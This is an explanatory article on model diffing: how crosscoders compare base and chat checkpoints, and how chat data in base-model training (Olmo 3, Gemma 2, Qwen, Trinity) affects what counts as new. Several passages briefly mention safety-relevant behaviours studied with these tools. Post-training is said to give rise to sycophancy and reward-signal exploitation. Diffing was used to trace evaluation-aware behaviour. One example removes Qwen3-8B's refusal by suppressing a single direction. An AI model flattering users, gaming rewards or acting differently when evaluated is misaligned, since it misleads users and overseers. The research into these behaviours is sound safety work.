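# Comparing base and chat models when the base model has already been trained on chat data

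## What a comparison of base and chat models is meant to show

Model diffing is the study of how training changes a model's representations and mechanisms. Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. Most often, they compare a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, with the chat model that the same developer trained from it to answer questions as an assistant. If a concept is in the chat model but not the base model, chat training appears to have added it.

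That inference depends on what the base model had already learned. The training data of base models often includes instructions, dialogues or chatbot output, either because developers added them deliberately or because the web contains so much of this material. A concept that the base model learned from it is present in both models and counts as shared, which makes the effect of training on dialogue look smaller than it was.

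### From raw text to an assistant

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights over a huge body of text so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. According to *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), web pages usually make up a large part of that text, alongside textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic data. No one marks which answers in the text are good. A textbook may deliberately print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A model with only this training can therefore complete a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong, which is a good continuation by the standard of its training.

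Mid-training is a later, shorter stage of pretraining on selected data. The term is recent. *OctoThinker* (2025), a paper on preparing models for reinforcement learning, traces it to a reported OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed definition. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bridge between pretraining and post-training that strengthens particular abilities, such as mathematics, coding and handling long inputs.

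Chan and colleagues treat mid-training data as unlabelled text, usually of higher quality and from a particular domain. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, say that it often includes instruction-formatted data as well. In their experiments, on models of up to a billion parameters, one of the five mid-training mixes drew on FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions with responses, and another centred on general knowledge and dialogue. So two researchers can both call a model "only pretrained" and have quite different training data in mind.

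Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only its errors on the response count. The developer wraps each pair in template tokens, which are the special tokens and role labels that mark the turns of a conversation. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, each answer is scored (for correctness, for example), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

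The released base is the checkpoint that a developer publishes as the base model, usually taken after mid-training and before post-training. "Base" therefore refers only to the checkpoint's place in the training sequence, whatever data it was trained on. Chan and colleagues, whose argument relies on a firm distinction between base and instruction-tuned models, concede that developers often mix instruction data into pretraining, deliberately or otherwise. They reply that only post-training systematically selects for good responses. That seems fair for their purpose, which is to decide whether anyone should grade a base model's reasoning. It is less helpful for working out where a concept came from, since a model can presumably learn what an assistant's reply looks like from a mixture of good and bad ones.

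### Concepts as directions

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Models appear to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so concepts have to share numbers instead of each having its own. Researchers call this superposition. They work from the assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list, and that the more strongly a concept is present, the more of its pattern the activations contain. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) identify this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as the basis for the methods below.

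Researchers can test the assumption by adding or subtracting one direction at a time while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model normally declines questions about the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square, but it answered them when researchers suppressed a single direction.

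A sparse autoencoder finds such directions without anyone listing the concepts beforehand. It is a small separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry, or latent, has a direction and an activation strength that varies from token to token. The latents have no labels, so researchers look at the passages where a latent is most active and try to work out what they have in common. For some latents, nobody finds a convincing answer.

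A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. The researcher runs the same text through both models, joins their activations end to end, and trains one dictionary on the result. Each latent has a single strength, common to both models, and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. A latent is chat-only if its direction for the base model has shrunk to almost nothing while its direction for the chat model has not, and shared if the two directions have similar lengths. How to measure these lengths and how far to trust them depend on how the dictionary is trained. Crosscoders can also be used for comparisons other than base and chat. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to a series of snapshots from pretraining.

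### Why researchers compare the two

Working out everything that goes on inside a large model is extremely hard, so one reason to compare base and chat models is to study only what post-training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, reason that because post-training takes far less compute than pretraining, its changes should be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model. Anthropic compares this to the way programmers review an update to a large program by reading the fifty lines that changed instead of all million.

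This premise is plausible, but nobody has quite established it. Minder and colleagues note that earlier researchers suspected that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already had, and that conclusive evidence is still missing. The relative amounts of compute also don't show which stage contained the dialogue.

Safety is the other motive. Much of what worries people about assistants seems to arise in post-training, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the exploitation of flaws in a reward signal. Refusal, which developers mostly want, is thought to arise there too. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) asks whether diffing could have caught an OpenAI update that made a model absurdly sycophantic before the company released it. Catching such an update is still a hope, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report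 that Anthropic used model diffing for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, to follow how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training.

Dumas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that base models can probably show these behaviours too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often they occur and what triggers them. If that is right, the chat model may be using a concept the base model already had in a new way, and a search for latents that exist only in the chat model would tend to miss that concept.

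### The "new in the chat model" reading

The habit of reading a chat-only latent as something new goes back to Anthropic's *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, October 2024), which introduced the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific group held between four and five thousand latents, about half a per cent of the total. The researchers took these to indicate features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. They also asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, and said that they could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents.

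In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of the 16,384 latents, about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Minder and colleagues later used a different training method on the same pair of models and found chat-only latents that respond to false statements, personal questions about the model itself, and various kinds of requests that the model refuses. These are roughly the concepts one would expect an assistant to need and a model that predicts web text to lack.

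Other findings fit less well with the assumption that the base model has never seen chatbot dialogue. One of the base-specific latents that Kissane and colleagues studied seems to fire when the assistant starts its reply, and Anthropic had found one in its own base model for dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues consider whether fine-tuning altered chatbot features that the base model already had. If so, a chat-only latent may be a revised version of an older concept.

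Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of Gemma's base model, step by step, with layers from the chat model. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid at first named ChatGPT and OpenAI. They guess that the chat model's layers supplied the notion of being a chatbot and the base model's layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from the training data. This does not prove that Google deliberately put chat data into Gemma's pretraining, since ordinary web pages often mention ChatGPT. But it suggests that a base model can already have some notion of a chatbot before post-training.

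### A thousand concepts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished chat model has 1,000 concepts related to being an assistant, such as what a request looks like, when to apologise and how to turn down a dangerous question. It learned 600 of them during mid-training on instructions and dialogues, and the other 400 during post-training. A researcher compares the chat model with the released base, which already has the 600, by training a crosscoder that works perfectly, with one latent for each concept. The researcher finds 400 chat-only latents.

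The count of 400 correctly measures what post-training added, but it leaves out 600 of the 1,000 concepts the model learned from all its training on dialogue. Those 600 are among the shared latents, along with thousands of concepts unrelated to chat, such as closing a bracket, so a reader can't detect the omission from the count alone. The same procedure would have found all 1,000 if it had used a checkpoint from before mid-training instead of the released base.

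Whether the comparison "understates" anything therefore depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know what the last stage did to a model before release can use an exposed base, a base checkpoint that has already trained on chat data, without losing anything. Someone who wants to know how training on conversations turns a text predictor into an assistant needs a clean reference, a checkpoint with little or no chat data behind it, or some way to compensate for not having one. Because the phrase "what chat training added" covers both questions, it is easy to mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second.

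Real models will not divide as neatly as the invented one. Exposure to instructions does not by itself show that a model learned much from them. When Liu and colleagues made FLAN data 5% of the mid-training mix for a one-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuned it on LIMA, a small set of instructions and answers, the loss was practically the same as without the FLAN data. Loss is a coarse measure and does not show which concepts the model represented before fine-tuning, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 600 is large.

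The label "shared" does not tell a researcher when a model learned something. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. The base model never picked a tool from the list in the prompt. After they passed its activations through a crosscoder, it did so in 6.8% of cases on average across 48 crosscoders, though never in the required format. They conclude that the intention to select a tool lies partly in directions common to both models. They attribute this to the joint training of the dictionary, so the result may reflect the crosscoder more than the base model. Anthropic similarly cautions that its method does not determine the origin of features it finds in only one model.

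To get from a list of latents to a claim about chat training, the researcher first has to find out what chat data the base model has seen and then choose the checkpoint to compare against, because both affect what "chat-only" means. The next steps are to train the dictionary and score its latents. The researcher then has to interpret the result in light of the base model's earlier exposure to chat data and check it on individual behaviours such as refusal. If further checkpoints or control runs are available, the researcher can use them to correct the comparison.

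## Finding out what chat data the base model has seen

Before training a crosscoder, a researcher can write an exposure record for the base model, which is a short account of what kind of chat data the checkpoint was trained on, how much, in what format, and what the evidence is. Most records will have gaps, because most developers publish little about their training data. Writing "unknown" in those gaps is still useful, because readers could take a blank to mean that the model saw no chat data.

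### Four routes of exposure

Some developers deliberately add instruction data, usually in mid-training, so the base model trains directly on requests followed by answers. The developer knows how many of these examples it added, even if it doesn't publish the number. The record should name the datasets, because "instruction data" covers very different material. Exam-style tasks with one-word answers presumably teach a model less about being an assistant than the conversations developers use in post-training.

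Developers also train base models on text that chat models wrote. They may ask a chat model to rewrite web pages, invent maths problems or write questions about an encyclopedia article. This text may contain no dialogue, but it probably has some of the chat model's vocabulary and style of explanation. A list of only the conversations in the training data would leave it out.

Web crawls pick up chatbot output even when nobody chooses to include it. People began posting ChatGPT's answers online after its release in November 2022, so a base model whose latest crawl is later than that could have seen them, though the date doesn't show that it did. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, included Meta's LLaMA 1 in their experiments because all its web pages predate the release. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated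 texts*, compare OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 to pre-nuclear steel, which is free of contamination because it predates atomic testing. They say nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' output, but this gives no estimate of the amount.

Safety filtering also belongs in the record because it can make a base model behave as if it had been through chat training, even though it adds no dialogue. If a developer deletes most passages in which someone answers a dangerous question, a larger share of the remaining replies to such questions may be refusals. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* initially proposed filtering as the main reason Google's Gemma 2 base model refuses requests. The commenter withdrew this after considering that LLaMA 1 also refuses, but still thought filtering could explain much of the fluent refusing in recent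 base models. Nobody in that discussion had an experiment to separate the effect of filtering from that of chat data.

### Olmo 3, a documented case

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training, and the institute has released the data and the intermediate checkpoints. An exposure record for Olmo 3 therefore requires little guesswork about what the developer did.

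Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. The team chose not to add question-answer pairs or chat examples at this stage, because such data rarely exist in large enough amounts to matter at that scale and affect benchmark scores so strongly that they would confuse comparisons between other sources. The web pages may still contain some chat data, since the crawls run to 31 December 2024, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

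The way the team selected web pages may have added to this exposure. The team trained a small classifier to score pages for quality, with ordinary web text as the bad examples and several instruction and question-answering collections as the good ones. These collections included UltraChat and WildChat, which consist of conversations with chatbots. The team then favoured high-scoring pages, repeating some up to seven times. A page that reads like a good chatbot answer would presumably score well, so the selection probably raised the share of such pages, though Ettinger and colleagues do not measure by how much.

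Mid-training used a mix of 100 billion tokens, so each per cent is about a billion tokens. Adding up the sources by kind gives these shares:

| Kind of data in the mid-training mix | Share |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3, the institute's own instruction data for post-training | 1.1% |
| Flan, tasks built from benchmarks with templates | 5.0% |
| Thinking traces, meaning problems with step-by-step reasoning (nine sources) | 8.3% |
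| Synthetic questions and answers (three sources) | 13.9% |
| Synthetic maths and code | 29.2% |
| Web pages, academic PDFs and existing code | 42.5% |

How much of this counts as chat data depends on the definition. Only Tülu 3, at 1.1%, is the kind of material developers normally use to make an assistant. Adding Flan and the thinking traces brings the total to 14.4%. Counting everything written by chat models could bring it to more than half. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and a chat version of Qwen2.5 wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. The record should give the separate figures, because a single total doesn't show what was counted.

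The mid-training mix contains only part of the chat data that the released base model was trained on. A third stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, used another 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About 66% of these came from the mid-training mix again. If the sample kept the same proportions, the smaller model trained on nearly 5 billion more tokens of instructions and thinking traces. Another 12% of the long-document data was academic PDFs into which the team had inserted passages generated by an earlier Olmo chat model, some of them written as a dialogue between a professor and a student, or as a game show.

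Instructions and thinking traces make up roughly 0.3% of the smaller model's six trillion training tokens. But they came at the end of training, when models memorise most strongly according to evidence cited by Ettinger and colleagues. Their share of the total is therefore a poor guide to how much the model learned from them.

One experiment shows that the base model learned something useful from these data before any post-training. The team trained on an intermediate version of the mix with and without the instructions and thinking traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The average score on benchmarks for base models was 48.8 without them and 50.7 with them. Maths scores rose most, from 43.1 to 48.7, and the other categories rose by one to three points. However, the experiment removed the instructions and thinking traces together, so it can't separate their effects. Because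 the benchmarks test knowledge and problem-solving, it also doesn't show whether the model learned what an assistant is or how one behaves, which is what matters for a comparison with the chat model.

### Conversations without a template

Ettinger and colleagues also tested how to format the Tülu 3 conversations by doing short training runs on different versions and evaluating the resulting models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The score was 49.43 with a version that left out the special tokens, but 0 with the chat template and its special tokens. The model trained with the template printed special tokens in its answers, which kept the scoring program from finding the solutions. On CruxEval, a test of predicting what code does, the score fell from 32.89 to 18.91.

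The team concluded that the damage came from introducing tokens that were absent from pretraining. The template itself was not the main problem, since the scores were 46.02 and 29.65 when the team kept it but wrote the markers in ordinary text. In the final mix, the team dropped the template as well as the new tokens and put a blank line between messages.

The released Olmo 3 base model was trained on more than a billion tokens of assistant data that had none of the tokens that mark text as chat. Someone searching the training data for those markers would miss the Tülu 3 conversations.

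### What Qwen, Gemma and newer models disclose

Few developers document their data so fully. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* quote Alibaba's report on Qwen2, an earlier model family, as saying that pretraining included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and synthetic text from Qwen 1.5 models. The quotations confirm two of the routes for Qwen2 but give no amounts. The commenters only suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. One adds that the Qwen2 base model follows both the Qwen 1.5 chat template and plain labels for user and assistant.

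The passage the commenters quote from the Qwen2 report describes data that the developer added, while the one they quote from the Gemma 2 report describes how Google filtered the pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The Gemma 2 passage doesn't mention instruction data, but that isn't evidence that there was none. One commenter believed that Google had not trained the base models on synthetic text from larger models, but offered this only as an opinion. Kissane and colleagues later listed the lack of information about Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 among the limitations of their work.

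The commenters also disagreed about whether such models are still base models. One argued that a model given instruction data near the end of training still predicts the next word on the internet. Another replied that the training objective is the same, but private instruction examples and synthetic text are not internet text. The second point matters more for model diffing, because the comparison depends on what data the base model has seen.

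The amounts can be much larger in newer models. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), recent coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and Kimi-Dev go through a mid-training stage with hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agentic data (records of a model working through a task with tools). The paper also reports that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no such interactions. A published base checkpoint for one of these models may therefore have seen a lot of agentic data or almost none, depending on whether it comes from before or after mid-training, so the record should state which.

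Ettinger and colleagues name Marin and Apertus as other recent projects that can be examined more closely because they publish data along with their checkpoints. They also note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so there is no base model to write a record for.

### Searching the training data

If the training data are public, a researcher can search them directly for chatbot text. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data. The tool keeps the rarest stretches, about one for every twenty tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the prompt and response.

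The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is a little like finding a word in a dictionary. For a chat model from the earlier OLMo 2 family, the index covers 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and a search takes about four and a half seconds on average.

An exposure record should include the training stage each match comes from. A researcher can have the chat model produce a typical greeting or apology and check whether the same wording occurs in documents from before post-training. If it does, the base model was at least trained on that wording. In one of the paper's examples, by contrast, a line of arithmetic in a model's solution to a competition problem matched the post-training data.

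The tool looks for matches within a sentence or line, so it can't detect that a document consists of messages with blank lines between them. Its mid-training index leaves out sources already used in pretraining, so a pretraining match may come from a document used in both stages. The paper also warns against treating a matching document as the cause of the model's output. A model can learn to write like a chatbot from thousands of pages without repeating any of their sentences, so a search with no matches doesn't show that the base model saw no chat data.

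The published tool covers three OLMo models older than Olmo 3. Its core is open source and the Olmo 3 data are public, so others could build an index for that data too. Only the developers of Qwen and Gemma could build one for those models.

### Quick checks on behaviour

A researcher without access to the data can ask the base model a question in the chat model's template and see whether it answers. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the Qwen 1.5 base with half a billion parameters answered without difficulty, while the Gemma 2 base with 9 billion parameters mostly repeated the question or produced nonsense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a later model from the same company as Qwen 1.5, and got gibberish.

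Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen infer that the chat format is a product of post-training. They may be right about the format, but we can't conclude much from that about whether the model has seen chat data. Olmo 3's base would probably fail the same test because it never trained on the special tokens, yet it has seen all of the Tülu 3 conversations in its mix. Small changes to the prompt format can also matter. Kissane and colleagues got usable replies from Gemma 2's base after they changed the role label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. A plausible explanation is that the base had learned about dialogue from transcripts with labels like these.

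A successful reply can also mislead, because base models are good at continuing whatever they are given, and a prompt that describes a polite AI assistant gives them something to imitate. A commenter reported that Pythia, a base model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only role labels and all of them when it included such a description. Kissane and colleagues left out the description when they tested LLaMA 1, so that the prompt would not produce the behavior they were testing for. A model may also repeat a question simply because it is too weak to answer it.

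The Olmo 3 formatting test suggests a check that is easier to interpret. If a base model prints the special tokens of a chat template when the prompt contains none of them, it has very likely trained on text that used them. A model that doesn't print them may still have seen conversations in another format. It would also make sense to ask the same questions with special tokens, with plain role labels and with only blank lines. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest giving the base model a few worked examples in an instruction format, though they did not try it. The format can also affect the diff itself, but here we use it only to find out what the base model recognises.

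Another quick check is to ask the model who made it. For example, Dumas and colleagues built hybrids of Gemma 2 2B and its chat model by replacing base layers with chat layers. The hybrids at first named ChatGPT and OpenAI. With half of the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt manner. It named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25.

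Dumas and colleagues presume that the base model's layers supplied the name ChatGPT. If so, the result is slight evidence against the idea that Google had put many conversations naming Gemma into pretraining, because we would then expect the hybrid to produce "Gemma" more readily. But a developer can remove names from its instruction data, so a base model that doesn't give a chatbot's name may still have been trained on plenty of dialogue.

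### An exposure record for two models

The record below covers the smaller Olmo 3 base and the Gemma 2 base models, which researchers have used in several published comparisons. The Olmo 3 base was trained on known amounts of chat data. Gemma 2 was probably exposed to chat data through the web, but it is unknown whether Google also added instruction data. The behavioural results for Gemma come from two model sizes, so they may not apply equally to both.

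| Entry | Olmo 3 7B base | Gemma 2 base, 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data added on purpose | Yes: Tülu 3 (1.1%) and Flan (5.0%) in mid-training, then again in the long-document stage | Unknown |
| Text written by chat models | Yes: thinking traces (8.3%) and much of the synthetic maths, code and questions | Unknown; one commenter thinks there was none from larger models |
| Chatbot output in web crawls | Possible: the main crawl runs to December 2024 and a smaller one to June 2025; amount unmeasured | Possible: training took place after ChatGPT's release; amount unmeasured |
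| Filtering | Blocklist for spam and adult sites; a quality classifier that used chatbot conversations as good examples | Removal of "unwanted or unsafe utterances" |
| Format of conversations | Blank lines between messages, no special tokens | Unknown |
| Template check | No published result; a failure would show little | 9B failed with the exact template and coped with a slightly altered one |
| Identity check | No published result | Hybrids of 2B with its chat model named ChatGPT and OpenAI |
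| Public training data | Yes | No |
| Main source | Ettinger and colleagues | *Base LLMs refuse too* and its comments; Dumas and colleagues |

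## Choosing the reference checkpoint

The exposure record shows that Olmo 3's released base is not a clean reference, but it may still be the right checkpoint to compare with the chat model. The choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out, and the question "what did chat training change?" can mean at least three things.

### Three questions

Two of these questions came up in the example of the invented model with 1,000 assistant concepts: what post-training alone changed in the released base, and what all the training on chat data changed, at whatever stage it happened. A researcher may also want to know what the same post-training would have done to a base trained without chat data, for example to judge whether the instructions in mid-training made any difference to the finished assistant.

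Each reading requires different models. To study post-training, the researcher compares the chat model with the released base. To study the effect of all chat data, the researcher would ideally compare the chat model with a model that had the same pretraining and mid-training except for the chat data. The hypothetical about a clean base requires that model and the chat model that the same post-training would produce from it. The researcher can then see whether post-training changed the clean base more than it changed the released base.

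For the invented model, the first comparison finds 400 concepts and the second finds all 1,000, but neither comparison measures how many concepts post-training would have taught a clean base. Post-training could have taught it all 1,000 if the post-training data cover the same material as the mid-training data. If the 400 later concepts build on the 600 earlier ones, it could have learned fewer than 400.

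There is some evidence that the starting checkpoint matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from only 5 billion tokens into mid-training. It trained both by reinforcement learning on the same stored answers to maths problems, with the same randomly assigned rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, its own accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later checkpoint's by 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

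Accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to how much a checkpoint improved. Two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

These experiments concern maths, and OLMo 2's mid-training data differ from its pretraining data in more than the amount of dialogue, so we can't conclude that chat data made the later checkpoint more responsive. But the experiments are a good reason not to estimate the effect of post-training on a clean base by adding and subtracting results from a base exposed to chat data.

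### The released base

The best argument for using the released base is that developers fine-tune it. A company adapting an open model has no use for a diff from a checkpoint nobody builds on. The released base also usually has the same architecture, size, tokenizer and context length as the chat model, so little apart from post-training can explain a difference between them. Most published comparisons use the released base too, which makes results easier to compare.

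The main argument against using a reference checkpoint that has already been trained on chat data is that whatever the model learned from that data counts as shared between the base and chat models. This can also distort comparisons between model families. If two developers make equally capable assistants from the same instruction data, but one moves half of the data into mid-training, its model will probably show fewer chat-only latents. A reader could mistakenly conclude that chat data changed that model less.

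Comparing a chat model with its released base doesn't always isolate the effects of post-training, because developers extend the context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at different points. According to Ettinger and colleagues, this happened before mid-training for Llama 3.1, after mid-training for the Qwen 2.5 and 3 models, and only after supervised fine-tuning for GLM 4.5. A diff between GLM 4.5 and its base would therefore include the effects of training on long documents as well as on conversations.

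Post-training also covers more than dialogue. Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, was trained with reinforcement learning on maths and code, so some of its chat-only latents may have more to do with checking a proof than with talking to a user. Even if the base model has seen no chat data, the diff measures the effects of post-training as a whole, not just of learning to chat.

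The released base is still a reasonable default, but a claim about where assistant concepts come from also requires comparison with an earlier checkpoint.

### The end of first-stage pretraining

If a developer added chat data only in mid-training, the last checkpoint before mid-training is the natural choice for a cleaner reference. That checkpoint is easy to get for Olmo 3. The *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says that the names of saved checkpoints begin with "stage1-step" for pretraining, "stage2-step" for mid-training and "stage3-step" for long-context training. Anyone who loads the model without naming a checkpoint gets the released base.

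The card's example of loading an earlier checkpoint uses step 10,000 of the first stage. With batches of about 4 million tokens, the model had seen roughly 40 billion tokens by then, less than 1% of the stage. The last step of the stage is a better reference for model diffing. The web data are much the same throughout, so an earlier checkpoint has been trained on the same kind of data but differs from the chat model in many more ways.

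One of those ways is how the model spreads information across its activations. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions the model uses. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The effective rank is 50 when the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions, and close to 1 when almost all of it lies along one direction.

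Li and colleagues found that the effective rank in the OLMo and Pythia models they studied fell early in pretraining, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again, while the loss fell almost steadily. So two checkpoints can organise their activations quite differently for reasons unrelated to chat data. A crosscoder would presumably turn some of that difference into model-specific latents, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

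Choosing the last step of stage one limits this problem but leaves others. The released base model went through mid-training and a long-context stage after that step, and only about a seventh of the mid-training mix was instructions and thinking traces. Ettinger and colleagues report that the model's average maths score rose from 23.5 at the end of stage one to 59.8 after mid-training, and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. A latent for setting up an equation could therefore easily look new in the chat model but have nothing to do with chat.

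The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is another difference. Developers lower it towards the end of training, and a model usually improves as they do so, even if the data stay the same. In Olmo 3 7B's first stage, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak, so the last stage-one checkpoint already has much of this improvement, unlike checkpoints that other developers save before lowering the rate.

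The long-context stage then raised the context length from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. For this, the team changed how some attention layers encode token positions, which may alter activations even on short texts. A diff from the end of stage one to the chat model therefore combines the effects of chat data, maths and code, long documents, a new position encoding and all of post-training. The tokenizer stayed the same, so both checkpoints split any text into the same tokens.

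Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem outside model diffing in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They measured how well seven stage-one checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B and the released base could tell which of nine sentences the researchers had tampered with inside the model's activations. They label the released base as including mid-training and long-context training. A diff from a stage-one checkpoint should carry the same label.

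Other families have similar pairs, but usually with much more training between the two. The table uses the token counts and maths scores that Ettinger and colleagues report, except for Trinity Large, which comes from the American company Arcee AI.

| Model | Earlier checkpoint | Later base checkpoint | Tokens in between | Share of training | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Stage 1, 5.9T | Stage 3, 6.05T | 0.15T | 2.5% | 23.5 → 54.4 |
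| Marin 32B | Phase 3, 5.4T | Mantis, 6.5T | 1.1T | 17% | 25.8 → 49.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | Pretrain, 12.3T | Stage 4, 15T | 2.7T | 18% | 46.1 → 72.8 |
| Apertus 8B | Phase 3, 12T | Phase 5, 15T | 3T | 20% | 19.2 → 29.3 |
| Trinity Large 400B | TrueBase, 10T | Base, 17T | 7T | 41% | – |

For Olmo 3 and Trinity Large, the developers say they added no instruction data before the earlier checkpoint. The other three models need their own records of exposure to instruction data before anyone can treat their earlier checkpoints as clean. Marin had not gone through a long-context stage when Ettinger and colleagues made their comparison, so long-context training can be ruled out as a cause for that model.

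Trinity Large is unusual because its developer published a checkpoint for this purpose. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* (2026) states that most base releases "have some instruction data baked in" and offers TrueBase as a baseline for researchers to probe. TrueBase was saved after 10 trillion tokens of training, with no instruction data and no lowering of the learning rate.

TrueBase's training data can still include text from chat models even though it contains no instructions. The team that prepared the full 17 trillion tokens of pretraining data generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, largely by rephrasing existing material. The two later phases of pretraining used only 7 trillion tokens in total. If all the synthetic text was used, at least 1 trillion tokens of it must have been in the first phase, making up at least a tenth of TrueBase's data.

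The later checkpoint also differs from TrueBase in several ways at once. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* describes training on 7 trillion more tokens, a falling learning rate and a context extension. The model has 400 billion parameters, far more than the models in most published crosscoder work.

For the smaller Trinity Mini, with 26 billion parameters, Arcee AI offers *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a checkpoint from just before the learning rate began to fall. It had been trained on a good deal of maths and code, which should narrow the gap in ability between the reference and the chat model. The researcher would still have to find out whether its training data also included instructions.

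### The end of mid-training

A checkpoint from after mid-training but before the long-context stage is not a clean reference, because it has already been trained on the instructions and thinking traces. It can still help identify which stage produced a latent, since a latent that is missing at this checkpoint but present in the released base probably came from the long-context stage.

The long-context stage of Olmo 3 7B was short and mostly reused mid-training data, but it changed the model's scores. Maths fell from 59.8 to 54.4, and general questions that require a written answer rose from 71.3 to 72.5. A researcher who ignores this stage because it seems irrelevant to chat could mistake such changes for effects of post-training.

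The 32-billion-parameter model needs more care. Its team ran mid-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the resulting weights. They also averaged several checkpoints from the end of the long-context run (three according to Ettinger and colleagues, four according to Ai2). Averaging changes the weights without any new data, so it is another possible cause of differences between checkpoints. The smaller model involves no averaging, so it is easier to start with.

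The order of training stages limits this option in other model families. A Llama 3.1 checkpoint from the end of mid-training would already include the long-context training. In Apertus, long documents were mixed into the final phase of pretraining, so there is no clear boundary at which to take a checkpoint.

### The supervised fine-tuning checkpoint

Some developers also publish the checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning but before preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Comparing this checkpoint with the final model shows what those later stages changed in a model that was already an assistant. Both models were trained on the chat template, so differences in how they handle the special tokens should matter less.

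A comparison that uses the fine-tuned checkpoint as its reference can miss a great deal. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers separate them less well. Laubrock had checkpoints from every stage for two of the models, and in both the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. A comparison starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint would have missed it.

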